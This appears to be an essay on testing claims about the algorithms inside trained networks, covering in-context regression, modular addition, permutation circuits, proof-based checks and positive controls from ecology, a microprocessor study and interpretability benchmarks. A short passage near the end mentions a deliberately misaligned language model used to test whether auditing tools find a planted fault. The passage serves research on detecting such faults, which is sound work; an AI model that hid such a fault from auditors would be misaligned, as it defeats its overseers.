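Recent work has not settled on one algorithm. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) says it is still unclear whether training produces gradient descent. It gives weights that would let a small transformer compute least squares directly, but the trained network did not fully match this design either. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that a trained transformer had about the same average error as four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. The network seemed too simple to carry out four steps, so the similar error was probably a coincidence.

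Comparing predictions prompt by prompt is a better test than comparing average errors, because two algorithms can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. For each of 512 prompts in a classification task, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) compares the trained network's loss, confidence in the right answer and overall uncertainty with those from one step of a form of gradient descent, and finds them similar.

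Even training a network to copy an algorithm may not make it learn that algorithm. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to reproduce the output of gradient descent. The transformer instead learned a variant that rescales each step. It could not match its target perfectly, so a precise enough comparison of outputs would have revealed the difference.

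A network's algorithm can also change without affecting its performance on ordinary prompts. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a simplified transformer that processes each prompt several times. Training it with more repetitions moved it towards a general gradient-descent solver. Its error on familiar kinds of prompt was already zero, so it improved only on unfamiliar ones.

These results are compatible if different networks learn different algorithms. Fu and colleagues point out that one step of gradient descent is an optimal solution for a single layer of simplified attention, but it may not be for 12 full layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the range of tasks in training affects which algorithm a network learns. None of this shows how language models trained on ordinary text learn from prompts, and earlier studies disagree about whether these models use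 anything like gradient descent.

### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for a network to do this. Both place the numbers around a circle, where 12 numbers would be 30° apart.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, so the answer is 1. A network that stores points as coordinates has to multiply the coordinates to add the angles. The pizza algorithm instead averages the coordinates of the two points and doubles the angle of the midpoint. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, which doubles to 30° and again gives 1.

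To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score. For inputs a and b, with θ = 30°, the scores are

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle.

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
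| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 7 + 1 because 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. The networks worked with 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite. The networks also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so pairs nearly opposite on one circle could be closer on another. Networks of both types were perfectly accurate, and only their scores could distinguish them.

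In a transformer whose attention was fixed, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. In a standard transformer, the scores depended much less on a − b, as the clock algorithm predicts. A researcher who had thought only of the clock might have accepted the 75% fit and dismissed the rest as noise. Considering both algorithms would still not have been enough, because only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all.

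Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step only by listing its outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained that the neurons perform this step by adding up many small contributions, whose sum approximates an integral.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the same trained networks and disputed that they use different algorithms. If attention in the clock network had already added the angles, the inputs to the next layer's neurons should lie on a circle, whereas midpoints fill a disc. They found a disc in both networks, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues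 that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

The disc is good evidence against the original account of what attention does in the clock network. But two networks can share an intermediate step and still process it differently afterwards. The final scores depended more on a − b in the pizza network than in the clock network (0.17 versus 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence), and a shared disc does not by itself explain that gap. Whether the networks count as using one algorithm or two also depends on how detailed the description is.

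### Matrices or sets of permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output the result, ab.

Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the matrix for ab followed by the reverse of c. The trace is highest when c = ab. In their main network, two kinds of matrix, 1×1 and 4×4, accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores. Removing the 4×4 product from the activations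 raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the 1×1 case. The neurons responded to sets of permutations called cosets, such as all those that move item 1 to position 5. For a neuron tied to that set, the contributions from a and b cancel when ab belongs to the set, so if the neuron is active, ab is not in the set. The 25 sets of this kind are enough to identify any permutation of five items.

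The scores cannot distinguish between these accounts. With 5×5 matrices, the trace is the number of items that ab and c put in the same position, which is also the number of these sets that contain both ab and c. If ab and c agree on three items, both methods give a score of 3. Using 4×4 matrices lowers every score by 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as they had predicted. Accuracy also stayed at 100% when they replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, and the loss fell. They argued that the matrix account did not predict the lower loss.

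The interventions are weak evidence for the coset explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network where that explanation could not hold and found results in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues proposed an account that includes both patterns. The 4×4 matrices act on a space in which five evenly spaced vectors stand for the five items, and each matrix rearranges these vectors. Neurons built from pairs of these vectors respond to cosets and also follow the matrices. Each earlier group had therefore found a real property of the neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together.

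The new account also explains why networks learn one of two kinds of 4×4 matrix much more often than the other, which had been a puzzle. A complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the common kind, which needs a set of at least five vectors, and 100 for the rare kind, which needs at least ten. These numbers follow from the mathematics, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the observed frequencies.

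*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proved that training drives each neuron in a two-layer network towards a single kind of matrix. This result explains one of the shared observations but does not settle how the neurons combine.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the rival explanations by trying to use each one to prove that a network is accurate. The method works as follows:

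1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a minimum for how far its score for the right answer exceeds every other score.
3. Calculate a maximum for how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that changes the answer.
4. Count the pair as proved correct if the minimum lead is larger than the maximum difference.

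If the lead is at least 10 and the difference is at most 4, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 12, the proof fails for that pair, although the network may still be right.

A computer can also find the exact accuracy by trying all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, so the proof is a useful test only if it is faster. A good explanation makes it faster by providing shortcuts. In Wu and colleagues' idealised network, symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair, so checking one is enough. The results for 100 networks were:

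| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% averages two very different groups of networks, since the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the networks' internals and found that 45 departed from their explanation, for example by lacking some of the necessary pairs of vectors. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

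A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the proof has to account for every way the real network differs from the idealised one. A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their estimates for the coset account may have been needlessly cautious. The matrix account also gave them no useful proof, because it left out how the neurons multiply and so provided no shortcut for that step. The method therefore complements interventions, which in this case were better at exposing a false explanation than at supporting a true one.

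### Testing a claim about an algorithm

Anyone who wants to claim that a network runs a particular algorithm can combine these methods:

1. List the rival algorithms, including any that give the same final answers by different steps. Model recovery can show whether the planned comparison would pick the right one.

2. Find inputs on which the rivals disagree. One way is to run them all on many random prompts and keep those with the largest differences. The network should be able to handle these inputs without further training, since retraining could change the algorithm.

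3. Predict an internal quantity that one rival needs and the others do not. In the regression network, Akyürek and colleagues could read the sum of y × x over the examples from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use that sum, and any successful network might contain the weights, so neither finding separates them. Newton's method also needs an approximate inverse of a matrix built from the inputs. In Fu and colleagues' design, the network stores each x multiplied by an approximation of this inverse, so a researcher could train a probe to look for those products and compare it with one trained on a random network.

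4. Change that quantity and check whether the output changes by the predicted amount. For Newton's method, one could replace the stored products with those from another prompt and calculate what the network should then predict. The researcher should also try the same intervention on a network that cannot be using the algorithm, as Wu and colleagues did.

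## Checking the procedure on systems whose mechanism is known

Testing a method on networks that cannot contain an algorithm is not enough, because a method that never finds anything would pass. A fair test also includes a positive control, in which the researcher applies the method to a system that they know contains the mechanism and checks whether the method finds it.

Two rates summarise the results. Sensitivity, another name for power, is the share of real mechanisms that the method detects. Specificity is the share of absent mechanisms that it correctly reports as absent. By the first section's rule for weighing evidence, a detection multiplies the odds that the mechanism is real by

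sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

If a method has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a detection multiplies the odds that the mechanism is present by 0.90/0.05 = 18. A method that always answers yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its detections leave the odds unchanged.

### Species on rocky shores

Ecologists can run a positive control on co-occurrence methods in places where they already know which species interact. Rocky shores suit this test because researchers have long watched animals feed there and removed species to see how the others respond. In *Species co-occurrence networks*, Freilich, Wieters and colleagues tried to recover 4,458 known links between species on the coast of central Chile from records of which species occurred in 3,847 half-metre squares at 49 sites. The links include feeding, competition and help, such as a kelp that gives a limpet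 somewhere to live.

The main method tested for significant correlations between the presence of one species and the presence of another. A second method compared the number of squares two species shared with the number expected by chance, as the studies of island birds did. Known links made up 47% of all possible links, so the last column shows how much a detection should change the estimated probability of a link from that starting point.

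| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability that a detected link is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.469 | 0.527 | 47% |
| Comparison with chance | 0.692 | 0.283 | 46% |

Neither method was useful for identifying which species interact. The correlation method flagged 46.9% of the species that interact and 47.3% of those that do not. It did best where a species fixed to the rock affects one that moves, but even there a detection multiplied the odds of an interaction by only about 1.2.

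These figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because they count a detection as correct even if its sign is wrong. Most of the harmful non-feeding interactions that the method detected, such as competition, appeared as positive associations, and so did most feeding links. A positive association therefore seems to be the usual result on this shore, however the two species interact.

Freilich and colleagues suggest several reasons for the errors. Species may prefer the same conditions, or their larvae may settle in the same places. A third species may affect both, although this explanation is hard to test because the network has 8,833 indirect links, about twice as many as direct ones. Interactions can also fail to show up in the data. For example, if the first larva to arrive keeps its place on the rock, the order of arrival may matter more than which species competes better.

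They tried to reduce the influence of the environment by analysing the high, middle and low shore separately. This detected fewer links, partly because each zone had fewer squares, so they compared each zone with 500 random samples of the same size from the whole shore. The middle and low zones still gave fewer detections than these samples, so some of the original detections probably came from species that share a preferred height. But predators and competitors can also confine a species to one height, and analysing a single zone cannot detect this effect. Ecologists faced the same dilemma when deciding whether to keep the species totals of island birds.

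The method seemed to do better on helpful interactions, detecting 77% of them. Freilich and colleagues plausibly attribute this to species that provide shelter, which let others live where they otherwise could not. But the method also flagged 70–80% of the most common species' non-interactions as interactions. If the species that provide shelter are mostly common ones, 77% may be little better than chance. Comparing detections and false alarms for the same species would settle this.

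*Can species interactions and species co-occurrence be reconciled?* (Barner, Coblentz and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar check on another rocky shore, using interactions that field experiments had measured. The researchers tried nine methods, from checkerboard statistics to machine learning. Each produced a different set of interacting species, and none matched the experiments more than 6% of the time. Changing the size of the squares or the type of interaction did not change this conclusion. The researchers infer that spatial associations measure a different process from experiments.

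Parasites give a clearer example of associations with the wrong sign. Fenton, Knowles and colleagues, in *The reliability of observational approaches for detecting interspecific parasite interactions*, studied worms and single-celled gut parasites in wild rodents, where experiments had shown how one affects the other. Correlations were often strong and highly significant but had the opposite sign to the experimental effect. This could happen if some animals are more exposed to parasites of every kind. The most reliable methods related an animal's worms in one month to its other parasites in the next, although Fenton and colleagues consider even these suitable only for certain infections and data sets.

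A method can fail one positive control and pass another, because each tests a particular claim. *Power laws in species' biotic interaction networks can be inferred from co-occurrence* (Galiana, Arnoldi and colleagues, 2023) examined ten networks of plants with their pollinators and insects with their parasites. Only about 18% of the pairs that occurred together interacted, but a simple model predicted quite accurately how many species would have few partners and how many would have a lot.

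The model gives each pair of species the same chance p of interacting at every site they share, so the chance that they interact at one or more of n shared sites is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.05, this is about 10% for two sites and 64% for twenty. Galiana and colleagues chose p to give the right total number of interactions, so the model's success is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would be. Researchers also had more chances to observe an interaction between species that met at many sites, which could produce part of the pattern. Even so, the model supports a claim about the distribution of partners, though it could not support one about any single pair.

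### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Neuroscientists can seldom check their results against a known mechanism in the brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a computer chip that engineers understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors and ran the Apple I, and a version of it ran Atari's game console. An earlier project had photographed the chip and built an accurate simulation of it. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they came from neurons.

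| Analysis | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types | There is one physical type, wired in different ways |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some are necessary for only one game | They do simple steps, such as addition, that are not specific to a game |
| Comparing switching with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting it |
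| Averaging activity over each region | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Reducing all activity to six signals | Some follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Correct, but this explains little about how the chip computes |

The removal experiment shows how an intervention can give an accurate result that still misleads. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of a few others stopped only one game, so a researcher could correctly say that Donkey Kong needs a certain transistor and the other two games do not. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would be wrong, because another program might need it too. Researchers make the same mistake when they treat a circuit as specific to one task without testing it on others.

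Jonas and Kording also compared their data with a baseline they had shuffled to make the transistors independent. The shuffled data did not reproduce how often many transistors switched together, even though the weak correlations between pairs had suggested independence. The comparison correctly showed that the transistors were coordinated, but transistors are coordinated in any working computer.

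Another analysis, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of two regions together predicts the second region better than the second region's own past does alone. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain in many ways. Brains are slower, noisier and far more parallel, a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved while a small team designed the chip. These differences could make the chip a poor stand-in for a brain, but Jonas and Kording argue that most of them should make it easier to analyse, since it is small and deterministic and a researcher can record and change every part.

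The reply is only partly convincing. A simpler system can still lack the property a method relies on. For example, averaging over a region is more useful if neighbouring units do similar things, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that this might be truer of brains. They also recorded only the start of three games, and agree that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation repeatedly. They set a high standard of success, since they wanted the analyses to lead towards an engineer's account of the chip, and several analyses found something true but fell far short of it. The study is therefore strong evidence that these methods can produce plausible results without revealing how a system works, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in brains.

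### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can make a closer stand-in for a trained network by building a network that contains an algorithm of their choice. The compiler Tracr, for example, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which component carries out each step. Shi and colleagues' two programmed circuits were positive controls of this kind. Both passed the tests of an ideal circuit, which shows that the tests can be passed even though most trained circuits failed them.

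However, Tracr gives each variable its own place in the activations, while trained networks may spread many features over the same ones. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 networks, each trained to implement a known circuit. The training uses the interchange intervention from the section on circuits, adjusting the weights until the swaps have the effects that the known circuit predicts.

Suppose the program adds two numbers and answers yes if the sum is above 10. It answers no for 3 and 4, and yes for 6 and 6. The researchers choose an attention head to hold the sum. They run the network on 3 and 4, replace that head's activations with those from 6 and 6, and adjust the weights until the output is yes. They also train the network so that swapping activations in components that should have no role doesn't change the output.

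When the mechanism is known, a researcher can count both the connections a method missed and the ones it wrongly added. If the planted circuit has 10 connections and a method proposes 12, of which 9 are right, the method missed one and added three. Measuring faithfulness could easily fail to reveal the extra three, since adding harmless connections to a circuit does not make it perform worse.

*InterpBench* also includes a network trained to follow a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had proposed for the "Mary" task in GPT-2. The network has six layers with four attention heads each, and 64 activations per token, compared with 768 in the small GPT-2. A method that finds this circuit can recover the proposed explanation when it is true, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 works this way.

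### Activations with known features

Sparse autoencoders need a different control because they are used to find features rather than circuits. The 3,200 random directions described earlier are one such control, but real features probably depend on one another. The benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, with 16,384 features, accounts for such dependence.

The benchmark reproduces the mismatch between reconstruction and good latents described earlier, along with two problems that researchers had seen in language models. SAEs do poorly at sparse probing, and the number of active latents creates a trade-off between latents missing their feature and responding when it is absent.

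Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature of size 5 along one also produces a reading of 0.5 along the other, and a flexible encoder can use such accidental readings to reduce its error. This problem would be hard to see in a language model, where the true features are unknown, and a researcher might have taken the better reconstruction for progress.

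The scores themselves need positive controls too. In addition to the 35 trained SAEs described earlier, Chanin included a perfect SAE, made directly from the first 4,096 true features, and three deliberately damaged ones. They test different things:

| Control | Latents' activity | Decoder's directions | What a sound score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect SAE | True | True | Rank it at or near the top |
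| Shuffled decoder | Same as in a trained SAE | Each latent has another's direction | Fall, if the score is meant to check directions |
| Random weights | Random | Random | Rank it near the bottom |

Shuffling the decoder cannot change a score that uses only the latents' activity, such as sparse probing. That score might still be a good measure of activity, but it isn't evidence that an SAE found the right directions. Chanin made two versions of the random SAE, one of which has about 25 active latents per input, like the trained SAE. Without this match, a score could separate trained from random SAEs just because one had more active latents.

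The perfect SAE's score is also a guide to how high a trained SAE can score on a test. If the perfect SAE scored only 0.8, a trained SAE that scored 0.75 would be close to the ceiling. If a trained SAE scored higher than the perfect one, the test would be rewarding something other than correct features.

### From artificial systems to natural ones

A method that succeeds on a planted mechanism may fail on a natural one, and success does not always carry over even between two natural systems. Sander, Wootton and Allesina (2017), in *Ecological network inference from long-term presence-absence data*, compared three ways of inferring interactions from records of which species were present. Each reproduced the structure of at least one real network, but none did so in both ecosystems studied.

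Failure is usually easier to generalise than success. If a method cannot recover a circuit from a small network with one clean algorithm, we have little reason to rely on it in a language model. The exception is a method that fails because it depends on something the test system lacks, as may have happened with the chip.

Researchers can narrow the gap by giving artificial systems the known properties of natural ones, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did. But their benchmark is a simulated baseline, so equifinality applies to it too. SAEs trained on language models might do poorly at sparse probing for a different reason than SAEs trained on the benchmark, and a remedy that works on the benchmark would then fail on a language model. It helps to change one property at a time, such as how strongly the features are correlated, and record the value at which the method starts to fail. Researchers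 can then ask whether the language model is likely to be in the range where the method works.

Planting a fault in a full-sized language model avoids many of these differences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used a deliberately misaligned model, so researchers knew what fault the agents should find. But training a model to behave in a certain way doesn't reveal which components produce the behaviour, so researchers can use such a model to test whether a tool detects the fault, but not whether it identifies the right circuit. A planted fault may also be stronger than one that arises by accident, so it is worth planting faults of several strengths, down to the weakest that would matter.

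Researchers can also run the positive control on the natural system itself. *Integrating experimental and observational approaches facilitates scaling species interactions to biodiversity patterns*, a 2026 study of alpine plants in Colorado, combines an experiment that removed neighbouring plants with a nearby survey of which species grow together. Competition in the experiment depended mainly on plant size, which was also the best predictor of which species grew together in the survey. This agreement concerns traits rather than individual pairs of species, and plants of different sizes may grow best in different soils, which could also explain the survey result. Still, the agreement gives ecologists a reason to use the survey to study competition in that tundra, which a test on artificial data could not provide.

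Interpretability researchers could do something similar. They could use slow, thorough interventions to establish a few circuits in a language model, then check whether a faster method recovers them before applying it to the rest of the model. The check would be only as reliable as the evidence for those first circuits, so the researchers should choose cases where several kinds of intervention agree. They should also hide the established circuits from whoever runs the faster method.
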